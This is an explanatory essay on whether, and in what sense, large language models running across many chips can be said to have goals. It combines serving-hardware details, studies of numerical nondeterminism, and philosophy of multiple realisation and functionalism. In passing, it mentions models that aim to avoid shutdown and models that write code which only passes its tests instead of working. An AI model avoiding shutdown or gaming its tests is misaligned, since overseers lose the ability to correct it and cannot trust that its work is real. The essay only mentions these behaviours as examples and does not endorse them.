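# Attributing goals to AI systems whose computation is distributed across hardware

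## What a goal is, and how a large model's computation is spread out

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by calculating with billions of stored numbers, and the larger ones need many chips to do it. The people who build, study and regulate these models often describe them as having goals, such as finishing a task, pleasing a user or, in the cases that worry safety researchers most, avoiding a shutdown. When people describe a person or an animal this way, it is obvious which individual has the goal. A large model has no single physical location, so it is much less clear what the description refers to or what would make it true. Philosophers have long argued over how mental states relate to underlying physical states, and computer scientists have more recently contributed formal measures of goal-directedness and experiments on trained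 networks.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner gives an AI system access to the shop's code and types "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so a module that pays again will charge people twice. If the system reads the logs and writes code that charges each order exactly once, it seems right to say that the system was aiming at single charges, or even that it wanted them. But the system runs on racks of chips in a data centre. No one chip did the whole calculation, each was probably working for other customers in the same second, and the owner's next message may go to a different building. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, wanted the single charges.

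### A working definition of a goal

As a working definition, a goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about across varied circumstances. The shop's assistant has the goal of charging customers only once if it still achieves that outcome when the logs come in a different format, when the first version of the code fails its tests, and when a software library is missing and it has to find another way.

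Accounts differ on what more is needed. Some philosophers hold that a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it is part of the best way to predict and explain its behaviour. Others also require an internal state that represents the outcome and guides behaviour towards it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no way of measuring goal-directedness can be objective, because each one only measures how well some formal model fits the system. The working definition leaves these disputes open. It also doesn't require anyone to have written the goal down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, which has the goal of discovering mathematical truths although the field never explicitly set itself that goal.

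The "varied circumstances" in the definition have to include some that block the usual route to the outcome, because otherwise mere effects would count as goals. The chips warm the air of the data centre on every request, in all sorts of circumstances, but nobody would call warm air their goal. If the operator installs stronger cooling, the air cools down and the calculation doesn't change to compensate. The assistant, by contrast, responds to a missing software library by changing its next steps in a way that restores the outcome.

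An instruction is different again. It is a piece of text in the model's input, and the outcome that the system tends towards may not match it. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents (models that carry out work in many steps, with tools). In 56% of them the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary, and the project itself held enough evidence to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added afterwards. The researchers then built 64 tasks like the shop's, each with five fixed requirements, of which the opening instruction covered two at most. Eight leading models lost 53 to 67 percentage points of success compared with their results on complete instructions. A prompt to treat the instruction as evidence raised scores by 16 to 34 points over a prompt to carry it out literally. The same model on the same request thus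 tends towards different outcomes depending on a few lines of framing. (A failed run doesn't show that the model lacked the goal of serving the owner. In some of them the agent simply never opened the record that would have settled the matter.)

The training objective is the quantity that a training procedure raises or lowers by adjusting the model's numbers, such as the error in predicting the next word or a score for code that passes its tests. The objective is part of the procedure, which leaves behind a set of numbers that did well by that measure, though quite different tendencies could have done equally well. A model rewarded for passing tests may tend towards writing code that works or towards writing code that passes the tests, and the two look the same until a test is faulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes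 the related point that the more capable a deployed system is, the less its success reveals about what drives it, since being helpful could also serve some other objective.

### Weights, activations, features and the KV cache

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In ordinary use, they are the same for every customer. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A forward pass is one run of an input through the model, and it ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The serving software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

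*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a network processes its input. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. One part of a layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part works on each token separately. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers find that some directions in this space represent things such as a place, a topic or a trait. Such a direction is called a feature, and its value on a given input is how far the arrow extends in that direction.

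Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries the feature for *Michael* to the position of *Jordan*. Later processing there combines the two names into a feature for the man and retrieves an associated feature, *plays basketball*, from the weights. Attention then carries that feature to the last position, and the model predicts "basketball". Since a feature is a direction, many of the numbers in the list usually contribute a little to it, and each number also contributes to many other features.

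Attention can only bring in earlier information if the system has kept it. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which works as an index of what sort of information is present, and a value, which carries the information. The KV cache is the store of these results. Later passes compare their own numbers with the keys and blend in the values that match best. Beckmann and Butlin work out the scale for Llama 3 70B, which they put at no more than a twentieth the size of frontier systems. Its pass at token 101 draws on

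$$8 \text{ heads} \times 80 \text{ layers} \times 100 \text{ earlier tokens} = 64{,}000$$

separate links to earlier positions, each with a signal of 128 numbers. The cache is thus far larger than the transcript of the conversation, although the transcript and the weights together are enough to compute it again.

### How many chips the weights need

Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 397 billion weights in 60 layers for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model that anyone can download. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, that comes to

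$$397 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 794 \text{ GB},$$

or roughly 800 GB. NVIDIA gives 288 GB of memory for its Rubin chip, which is now in full production. Dividing one by the other gives 2.76, so the weights alone need three chips. Three would leave about 70 GB for everything else, including the KV caches of all the conversations in progress, and Qwen's own sample commands spread the model over eight chips. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, is larger: *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. At two bytes each they would fill 5.6 TB, which is twenty Rubins.

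The number of chips isn't a fixed property of the model, though. vLLM's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, a deployment guide for a widely used serving program, lists a version with coarsely rounded weights that takes up 239 GB and fits on one 288 GB chip from AMD. The guide also has working set-ups for Nvidia chips and for Huawei ones with only 64 GB each. (Rounding the weights changes the calculation a little, so the compressed version is a close relative of the original and not exactly the same function.)

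### Dividing one calculation

The shop owner's request therefore usually goes to a model that runs on several chips. *Scaling LLM Inference via Parallelism* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) defines two basic ways to divide the network among them, which operators combine. Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to consecutive chips. With four chips, the first would run layers 1 to 15 of the Qwen model and pass its activations to the second. Tensor parallelism divides the work inside each layer, so all the chips calculate on the same token at the same time.

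The choice of layout depends on the workload. Mirzaei and Mitra find that layouts with more pipeline parallelism suit workloads dominated by long prompts, while layouts with more tensor parallelism suit those dominated by long answers. The choice does not depend on what the text is about or on any goal the model may have.

Under pipeline parallelism, a given layer's activations sit on a single chip. Under tensor parallelism, *MCF* (2026) explains, the chips usually split a layer's large tables of weights by rows or columns, and each chip computes a partial result. The chips then combine these in an exchange such as an all-reduce, which adds up the partial results and gives every chip the total. A toy example with two chips shows how this affects a feature. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and the feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature's value is then 0.6 times the first number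 plus 0.8 times the second.

Chip A has two inputs, 2 and 1, and a pair of weights for each. Chip B has the inputs 1 and 2 and its own weights. Their partial results are

$$A:\; 2\,(2,\,1) + 1\,(1,\,-2) = (5,\,0) \qquad\quad B:\; 1\,(-2,\,1) + 2\,(1,\,2) = (0,\,5).$$

Chip A's part measures 3 along the feature's direction, and chip B's measures 4. The two parts add up to the layer's actual output, (5, 5), where the feature's value is 7. Neither chip holds that value until the exchange, after which both hold the full output (5, 5).

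One might think of chip A's 3 as a weaker reading of the same feature, but it isn't one. Suppose that on another request chip A has exactly the same inputs, while chip B's are 2 and −1. Chip B now gets

$$2\,(-2,\,1) - 1\,(1,\,2) = (-5,\,0),$$

the sum is (0, 0) and the feature's value is 0. Chip A's part is 3 in both cases, so nothing on chip A separates a request where the feature is strong from one where it is absent. Until the exchange, the feature's value is a fact about the two chips taken together. *Charon* (2026), a simulator for large training and serving systems, puts this kind of exchange in each layer, which for the Qwen model would mean at least sixty exchanges on every pass.

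In many current models, known as mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step selects a few of them for each token. The Qwen model has 512 experts per layer and uses ten of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share. Over sixty layers, the router makes 600 selections per token, and only 17 billion of the 397 billion weights (about 4%) are used in any one pass. *RTP-LLM* (2026), on Alibaba's own serving engine, describes spreading the experts across different chips. Two neighbouring words of the reply to the shop owner may therefore take different paths through the hardware and use largely different weights. But Beckmann and Butlin point out that all tokens use the same attention layers, and that each expert reads from the same running list of numbers and adds its result to it. Routing changes which weights update the list,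 but not the pattern in which information flows between layers and tokens.

### Sharing chips and moving conversations

The chips process other users' conversations along with the shop owner's. Producing text one token at a time takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory, so it is more efficient to fetch a weight once and apply it to many conversations. vLLM's guide gives a default limit of 1,024 text sequences in process at once. It also reports a measurement in which two Nvidia B200 chips served sixteen coding sessions together and produced 936 tokens per second per chip, or about 117 per second for each session. The shop owner's session shares the weights with the other sessions in its batch but has its own activations and KV cache, which are stored in memory alongside theirs.

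Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, adds that the same processor cores handle different layers and different users' inputs in rapid succession, and that no part of the chip is permanently dedicated to one role. He also notes that successive responses, or even different parts of one response, are not guaranteed to run on the same processors. Whether this sharing of cores affects what the hardware can count as computing is a separate dispute.

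A single response often changes machines partway. In the first phase, called prefill, the system processes the whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer token by token. Prefill needs fast arithmetic, while decode needs fast memory. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls running the two phases on different machines the standard architecture for large services. The prefill machine then has to send the cache to the decode machine. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, one conventional model on eight chips produces cache at about 60 gigabits per second, more than a typical machine's link to another data centre can carry. Newer designs have a much lower rate, in one case under 5 gigabits per second, because most of their layers keep a small summary of fixed size or look back only a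 short way.

Because of that saving, the paper's system can send long prompts to a separate cluster, which returns the cache over ordinary network lines. In a case study with a trillion-parameter model, the system served 54% more traffic than a conventional one. With such a system, one data centre could process the shop's logs and code, and another could write the reply.

A conversation can also move to different hardware between turns. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes the simple version, in which a load balancer sends each message to whichever server is free, the server discards its cache after replying, and the next server recomputes the whole history from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin cite the philosopher David Chalmers's example, in which one pass runs in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. Discarding the cache is wasteful when conversations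 are long, and operators now often keep it. One configuration in vLLM's guide sets aside 160 GiB of ordinary memory to keep the caches from earlier turns, and the system in *Prefill-as-a-Service* routes the next request partly according to where the conversation's cache is stored.

When the shop owner sends a second message, the cache may still be on the old machine, may be moved to a new one, or may no longer exist. If it no longer exists, the new server rebuilds it from the transcript. The same tokens and weights produce the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences when chips add numbers in a different order. But the rebuilt cache is only as complete as the transcript. Qwen notes that most search agents built on its model drop earlier tool results from the history once they pass a set length, and a cache computed from the shortened history lacks whatever the dropped text had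 contributed. Philosophers who ask which entity a goal belongs to disagree about whether the conversation still involves the same subject after a rebuild.

### Three senses of "distributed"

If something inside the model stands for single charges, it is probably a pattern over many activations, each of which also takes part in other patterns, and the weights behind it are used for many other things too. This distribution over weights and activations would exist even if the whole model ran on one chip. It raises the questions of whether a goal has to be a separate part of the network, and whether having a goal means being in a particular kind of physical state.

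Distribution over machines means that a request is processed across many pieces of hardware. This raises the questions of when a scattered and shared set of chips counts as carrying out one computation, and whether a goal can belong to hardware that works on it for a few milliseconds at a time.

Finally, operators run the same weights on many groups of chips at once, each with its own batch of conversations. An agent working on the shop's code may also hand parts of the job to other agents. Spreading computation over copies or agents raises the questions of whether there is one goal, repeated, or many goals, and whether a group can have a goal that none of its members has.

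A system can be distributed in one of these senses without the others. The compressed Qwen model runs on a single AMD chip, but its features are spread over thousands of activations. A payroll database may run on a hundred servers and store each salary in its own labelled field. A thousand identical thermostats are copies, each simple and self-contained. The two-chip calculation is distributed over both activations and machines. Its feature is a direction across both output numbers, and would be the same on a single chip, because dividing the sum between two chips changed only where the partial results were stored.

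## Whether having a goal is being in one kind of physical state

Suppose the shop owner's assistant runs on Nvidia chips on Monday and AMD chips on Tuesday, and on both days it aims to charge each order once. The circuits, the voltages and the order in which the chips add numbers all differ. If having this goal is being in one kind of physical state, either the two machines share that kind of state despite these differences, or the assistant lost its goal when it changed chips. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued over a version of this problem, which is whether pain can be one kind of brain state if people, octopuses and perhaps robots can all feel it.

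### Types, tokens, supervenience and roles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains types and tokens with the string "1 1 2". The string contains two types of numeral but three tokens, because the 1 occurs twice.

Type identity is the claim that a mental kind, such as pain or a certain goal, is the same thing as some physical kind. The usual example is water and H2O, since everything that is water is H2O and vice versa. In computing, having a clock speed of 2 GHz is the same thing as having a timing signal that oscillates two billion times a second, whoever made the chip.

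Token identity is the weaker claim that each occurrence of a mental state is a physical event, which allows two occurrences of the same state to be physical events of quite different kinds. Every payment of ten dollars is a physical event, though handing over a banknote has little in common physically with a bank transfer. Likewise, something physical happens each time somebody runs a "copy" command, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that no single physical process occurs on all the hardware that can run it.

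One set of facts supervenes on another when the first can't differ without a difference in the second. What a newspaper photograph shows supervenes on its dots, because two prints with exactly the same dots can't show different faces, though different arrangements of dots can show the same face. Likewise, two memory chips in the same electrical state, connected to the same circuits, can't hold different files. If goals supervene on physical facts, two systems can't differ in their goals without differing physically. The physical facts have to include more than the chips, since whether a step leads to a single charge also depends on the payment company's software.

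Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its functional role, which is what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. Mousetraps are defined in a similar way, since a spring on a board and a ramp over a bucket are both mousetraps if they catch mice. On this view, the goal of avoiding double charges would be a state that arises from the owner's request and the shop's logs, combines with information about how payments fail, and leads to steps that prevent double charges, and to new steps when those fail.

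### The argument from multiple realisation

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that one mental state can have physically different realisers, and that this counts against type identity. Applied to goals, his argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If having a certain goal were being in a certain physical kind of state, everything with that goal would be in a state of that kind.
2. Things with the same goal are not all in a state of any one physical kind.
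3. So having that goal is not being in a certain physical kind of state.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Putnam's evidence was that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem to feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly. The identity theorists of the time held that the identities between mental and physical states were laws of nature, so these would have to hold for any physically possible creature, including robots and Martians. They meant the theory to cover every mental state, so a single counterexample would refute it.

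Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to all sciences above physics. As philosophers then understood reduction, reducing psychology to physics required laws linking each psychological kind to a physical kind. If many different physical states can realise the same psychological kind, the physical side of such a law becomes a long list joined by "or", and Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to appear in any law of physics. Zenon Pylyshyn later gave an example of what a purely physical description leaves out. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, takes out a phone and presses 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows that the pedestrian wants to call for help can predict the next key. A description of nerve signals and muscle contractions covers only one of the countless ways a person can learn the emergency number, notice a crash and press a key.

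### Identity within one kind of system

In 1969, David Lewis challenged the premise that everything with the goal would be in the same kind of physical state, which seems to follow from the meaning of "identical". He argued that identity claims often carry an unstated restriction. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" are compatible if the first is about this week and the second is about last week. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

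Scientists accept identities of this sort for temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid it is a different quantity, because the molecules can only vibrate in place, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists still treat temperature as a textbook case of reduction. However, this reply requires giving up the claim that Putnam attacked, which is that everything in pain, or everything with a certain goal, is in the same kind of physical state.

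Jaegwon Kim turned the variety of realisers against Fodor's side. Jade, in his example, is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike. Tests on a thousand pieces of jadeite tell a geologist little about nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for stating laws. If the realisers of a goal are as different as the two minerals, Kim's opponents have a dilemma. They can treat the goal as one kind with a list of realisers, but then what researchers learn from one system gives them no reason to expect the same of the next. Or they can give up the general kind and accept a separate reduction for each type of structure $S$, with laws of the form

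$$\text{if } x \text{ has structure } S, \text{ then } x \text{ has goal } G \iff x \text{ is in physical state } P_S.$$

Kim expected these structures to be narrower than biological species, and for a large AI model they could be very narrow. A law about the voltages in eight Nvidia chips running in one number format would not cover the same conversation after it moved to other hardware, which can happen partway through a reply.

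Defenders of reduction reply that a gas's temperature can be reduced to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, which can stay the same while the molecules rearrange. The equivalent in a network would be a quantity like the feature value in the two-chip example, where partial results of 3 and 4 added up to 7, just as 5 and 2 would have. Whether goals are more like temperature or jade is therefore partly an empirical question. If tests of a model on one make of chip predict how it behaves on another, Kim's worry about jade doesn't apply to that change of hardware.

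### How finely to describe the two sides

Other critics dispute the premise that things with the same goal differ in physical kind. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers reach this conclusion by describing mental states in less detail than brain states. These philosophers count a human's hunger and an octopus's hunger as the same state, despite obvious differences in what triggers it and how the animal responds, but treat small differences in tissue as differences in kind. Neuroscientists, by contrast, routinely study vision in macaques to learn about vision in humans, which assumes that the two species have brain areas of the same kind.

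The objection applies to the Monday and Tuesday example, which compares a very coarse description, "it aims at single charges", with a very fine one, "these voltages in this Nvidia chip". A coarser description of the hardware, such as "it multiplies these inputs by these weights", is true of both machines.

McGrath and Russin (2024) reply in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that this kind of rescue doesn't save the identity theory, because a "brain state" shared by a person and an artificial network has to be defined by what it does, and many different materials can realise a state defined that way. Their point seems right for chips. An activation value of 0.7 is the number that some physical quantity stands for, whether that quantity is a charge, a current or a pattern of magnetisation. The state that the two machines share is therefore computational, and functionalists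 never denied that there were shared states of that sort.

McGrath and Russin also argue that Bechtel and Mundale draw the wrong lesson from neuroscience. Even if minds are multiply realisable, studying brains or chips could still teach us about them. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can learn something from seeing that the eight pieces in the front row have the same shape, even though a coconut could serve as a pawn. Similarly, a researcher can look for evidence of a goal in a network's activations without believing that the goal is identical to them.

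### Which physical differences matter

Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, accept that physical variation is everywhere but deny that most of it amounts to multiple realisation. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours don't realise the kind "corkscrew" in two ways, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two corkscrews whose handles differ slightly in length don't either. Length does matter for pulling corks, but small differences in length are normal among corkscrews of one design. On their account, multiple realisation requires two systems that one science classes together and another separates. The features that separate them must be among those that make them members of the shared kind, and the difference must go beyond ordinary variation within that kind.

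By this standard, moving the assistant from Nvidia to AMD hardware looks like swapping a steel corkscrew for an aluminium one, and Shapiro had already argued in 2000 that such a swap is not multiple realisation. A better candidate is a pair of systems that are, in Polger and Shapiro's phrase, "differently the same" because they reach the same outcome by different means. For example, one program might avoid double charges by checking whether a payment has gone through before trying again, while another might attach a unique number to each order so that the payment company ignores repeats.

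Shapiro had also posed a dilemma. If two realisers share the properties that matter for the job, they aren't really different realisers. If they don't, few interesting laws will hold of both, though dull ones such as "all mousetraps can catch mice" will. Kenneth Aizawa answers that differences can compensate for each other, so that different combinations of properties yield exactly the same result. For example, partial results of 3 and 4 have the same sum as 5 and 2. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that Polger and Shapiro's conditions would probably exclude many cases that biologists find especially interesting, in which an organism keeps up a function despite changes to its parts. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* goes further and argues that multiple realisation is not scarce among living things even by Polger and Shapiro's own criterion.

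The strength of the argument from multiple realisation for AI systems depends a good deal on what a goal is. Polger and Shapiro argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing the psychological function that produces the behaviour. If a goal requires an internal state that represents the outcome, their point applies, and one would have to examine both systems' programs before concluding that they have the same goal. But if a system has a goal whenever ascribing it is part of the best way to predict what the system does, then two systems share a goal if their behaviour matches over a wide enough range of circumstances. On that view, physically different systems with the same goal are easy to find, so type identity fails for goals even if it holds for pain.

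### Lewis's functionalism

Many philosophers took multiple realisation to show that functionalism is true and the identity theory false, but Lewis thought that functionalism led to an identity theory. In a 1972 paper, he compared mental terms to the names in a detective's reconstruction of a crime. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to commit the murder and describes what each did. The listeners then discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the description, so X is Plum. In the same way, everyday psychology describes the causes and effects of pain, and pain is identical with the state that scientists find to fit that description.

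For a system $S$ and the role $R$ of a certain goal, Lewis's approach gives

$$G_S = \text{the state } x \text{ of } S \text{ such that } x \text{ plays role } R \text{ in } S.$$

The same role may be played by different physical states in different systems. Lewis later described a Martian whose pain consists in the swelling of fluid-filled cavities in its feet. The Martian really is in pain, as a human can be, because the swelling plays the same role in Martians as the firing of certain neurons does in people. Similarly, the goal of the shop's assistant could be one pattern of charges in one machine and a different pattern in another. Each pattern would be an ordinary physical state, and both systems would have the goal.

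Other functionalists identify the goal with the property of having some state that plays the role. On their account the two machines share the goal itself, while on Lewis's they share only that property. The accounts differ about what the word "goal" names, but not about what the assistant will do or whether one can truly say that it has the goal on both days. By writing "the state", Lewis assumes that exactly one state plays the role, which may be false of a network that holds several redundant representations of its goal.

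### A realiser spread over many machines

Token identity requires each occurrence of a goal to be a physical event, but the event need not happen in one place. A game of correspondence chess between players in Oslo and Lima is a physical event with parts on two continents. Similarly, the occurrence of the assistant's goal during one reply could be a physical event that includes currents in eight chips, signals on the cables between them and the contents of a cache in another building.

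Carl Gillett's work on realisation helps to describe such cases. He distinguishes "flat" realisation, in which the same object has both the realised property and the realising one, from "dimensioned" realisation, in which a whole has the realised property and its parts have the realising ones. He holds that scientific explanations use the dimensioned sort. In the two-chip example, the pair of chips had the feature value 7 before the exchange, although neither chip had it individually. Token identity still requires an account of which events in a data centre belong to the assistant's computation, since the same chips are processing other people's conversations.

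The best-known test of intuitions about minds realised in scattered parts comes from Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block imagined the government of China using a billion people to realise a human mind. Each person has a two-way radio linked to certain other people and to an artificial body, and follows simple rules about when to send which signal. Together they reproduce the functional organisation of a human mind, so the body behaves as a person would. If functionalism is true, the whole system should have that person's mental states. Block thought there was good reason to doubt that it had any, and especially that it felt anything.

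Distance and speed are weak reasons to doubt that the nation has a mind. It would think slowly, because a person takes much longer than a nerve cell to respond to a signal, but Block saw no contradiction in meeting intelligent beings so slow that people could communicate with them only through something like time-lapse photography. A more promising reason for doubt is that the nation's parts are people, with minds of their own. To exclude swarms of bees, Putnam had added a condition to his functionalism that no creature that feels pain can have parts that separately meet the conditions for feeling pain. Block replied with another thought experiment, in which tiny aliens build ships that behave exactly like elementary particles, and a person who eats the local food gradually comes to consist of them. It would be odd if this ended the person's mental life. Putnam's condition also wouldn't exclude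 a data centre, because no single chip has the organisation of a mind.

Block's example is much stronger against functionalism about consciousness than against functionalism about goals. It relies on the thought that something could have the right organisation and feel nothing. On the working definition of a goal, there is no obvious way for something to have the right organisation and lack the goal. Suppose the artificial body runs a shop and finds a new way to avoid double charges every time somebody blocks the old one. An observer who denies that it has the goal of avoiding double charges will have trouble predicting what it does next, and can't point to anything missing from the definition. It doesn't matter that most people in the nation have never heard of the shop. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have real goals can still apply Block's doubt to goals, but then needs a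 separate argument that goals require consciousness.

### How rounding changes what a model writes

The nation and the brain in Block's story follow the same functional organisation exactly. Real chips running the same weights only do so approximately. They store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example,

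$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000 + 4 \to 1000, \qquad\quad 1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1000 + 8 \to 1010.$$

In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. The feature value 7 could therefore come out as 6.97 on one machine and 7.03 on another. Both are far from 0, the value that meant the feature was absent, but errors can build up over many layers, and they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software always chose the more likely token, so the two runs wrote different words and continued from different texts.

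Yuan and colleagues ran four models on twelve set-ups that combined two types of Nvidia chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. With one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the examples produced different texts in different set-ups at BF16. At FP32, a 32-bit format, only 2.2% did. The model's accuracy at BF16 had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across set-ups on those problems, but nine points on a harder set. (The harder set has only 30 problems, so one changed answer shifts the score by more than three points.)

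A model's answer can even depend on how many other customers are using it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-weight Qwen model 1,000 times, again with software that always takes the likeliest token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The responses differed because the order in which the chips add numbers depends on how many requests they process together, which varies with demand, and not because information leaked from other conversations. After the researchers rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were the same.

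Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, compared an Nvidia chip with an AMD one. For Jais, an 8-billion-weight model, fewer than 10% of the scores for possible next tokens were identical to the last bit. Whole responses matched 93.5% of the time for Jais, whose answers averaged only 12.5 tokens, but 34% and 16% of the time for two other models and less than 1% for a fourth. In one mixture-of-experts model, the two chips sometimes sent the same token to different experts, so they used different weights for it.

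Different texts can still do the same job. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same chip in BF16 and in another 16-bit format. Changing the format changed between 49% and 100% of outputs, depending on the model and the task. But when a 3-billion-weight Qwen model wrote short programs, the two versions either both worked or both failed 97.6% of the time, although only 26.2% of the texts were identical. Results matched less often in mathematics, where 19% of the same model's answers to a set of school problems switched between right and wrong.

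The largest comparison of chips suggests that the make of chip hardly affects average accuracy. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested seven models on Nvidia and AMD hardware with questions about long documents, and found accuracy differences of 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points. Changing the randomness setting, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token, made a bigger difference on a single make of chip. One further model differed by two to three points between makes, which Roig suspects was due to different software versions. Lower precision mattered somewhat more than the make of chip. An 8-bit version of a large Qwen model scored 1.3 points below the 16-bit version on Nvidia and 2.0 points below it on AMD.

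Some differences between chips are not caused by rounding. *Mind the Gap (2025)* reports 13 basic operations that gave wrong results, data types or array shapes on a Huawei platform. In another case, converting the same number to an integer gave the largest possible 64-bit integer on Nvidia and −4,294,967,296 on AMD. Depending on where it occurs, an error like that could make copies of a model on different chips carry out quite different functions.

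### When two runs have the same goal

If two runs had to compute identical numbers to have the same goal, hardly any two runs on different chips would share a goal. Requiring identical text would also be too strict, since two differently worded answers can give the same birthplace for Feynman, and many different programs can charge an order once. Comparing outcomes across varied circumstances seems to fit the working definition better.

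Suppose an engineer gives the assistant the checkout problem 200 times on each make of chip, with different log formats, failed tests and missing libraries, and it achieves single charges in 94% of the runs on Nvidia and 93% on AMD. The engineer should then check how much the results differ between two identical servers. In Roig's data, one Qwen model made up answers 2.58 percentage points more often on Nvidia than on AMD, but two servers with the same Nvidia chips differed by 2.38 points. If the gap between makes of chip is no larger than the gap between identical machines, there is no reason to say that the model has different goals on different makes. A fall from 94% to 60% could indicate different goals, but the engineer would still have to find out whether the assistant had stopped aiming at single charges or had become worse at achieving them. None of the experiments on rounding put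 such obstacles in a model's way, so their accuracy results are only indirect evidence about goals.

Matching averages can also hide a real difference between two runs. Suppose the assistant is almost evenly balanced between checking whether the payment went through and sending it again, and rounding leads it to check on Monday and resend on Tuesday. The chosen plan becomes part of the text, and later steps build on it. If the assistant then works around every obstacle to resending the payment, Tuesday's run tends towards a different outcome from Monday's. The two runs have ended up with different goals, although they began with the same weights, request and mixed tendency. If the assistant instead notices the risk of double charges a few steps later and changes its plan, the rounding affected only the steps it took.

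If a goal requires an internal representation, that representation must also persist when the hardware changes. Its exact numerical values matter less than the distinctions between states. A feature with a value of 6.97 instead of 7 can still guide behaviour in the same way, as long as the rest of the network responds to both values alike.

### Whether separately trained networks could share a goal

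Two networks can differ in all their weights and still compute the same thing. In the two-chip example, one could swap the two output numbers throughout the network, along with all the weights that produce and read them. The feature's direction would change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), but, rounding aside, the network's computation would not change. Ten interchangeable units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. So a goal can't be a fixed list of values at fixed positions, unless one accepts that relabelling the units changes the goal. Polger and Shapiro could dismiss the relabelling as irrelevant, as they do the colour of a corkscrew.

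Networks that start from different random weights and learn from different data are a harder case, because they usually compute different functions. Putnam himself came to see this as a problem for functionalism, and in 1988 he argued that creatures can share a mental state even if their computational states differ as well as their physical ones. If he was right, two separately trained networks could both aim at single charges without sharing any computation specific to that goal. An account of goals in terms of prediction allows for this. An account that requires a representation also allows for it, provided that each network has some state that represents the outcome and guides its behaviour, even if the two states are different.

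Little direct evidence exists on how closely such networks would agree. Fuadi and colleagues trained several copies of a small model, all from the same starting weights, to imitate a larger one. Changing only the make of chip that ran the larger model altered 431 (3.1%) of the copy's answers on a multiple-choice test, while changing the order of the training data altered 2,445. But the copies scored about 26% on the test, where guessing gives 25%, so many of those answers were probably close to arbitrary and are weak evidence of stable tendencies.

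Engineers have good reason to expect the same weights to produce the same behaviour on two makes of chip, even in untested circumstances, because both chips carry out nearly the same arithmetic. That reason doesn't apply to two separately trained networks, since one might tend to write code that works and the other code that only passes its tests.

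## When a physical system counts as carrying out a computation

The claim that two chips carry out nearly the same arithmetic assumes there is a fact about which arithmetic a chip carries out. Any account that ties goals to computations makes the same assumption. If the assistant has the goal of single charges because it runs a certain program, then anything that runs the program has that goal too, so we need a way to tell which things run it. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that nearly everything runs any given program. He had helped found functionalism but had since turned against it, and his argument was aimed at the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program.

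### A rock that runs a program

Putnam's argument concerns finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. One of the simplest has two states, A and B, and its rules are to go from A to B and from B to A. If it starts in A at noon and moves once a minute until 12:07, it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B.

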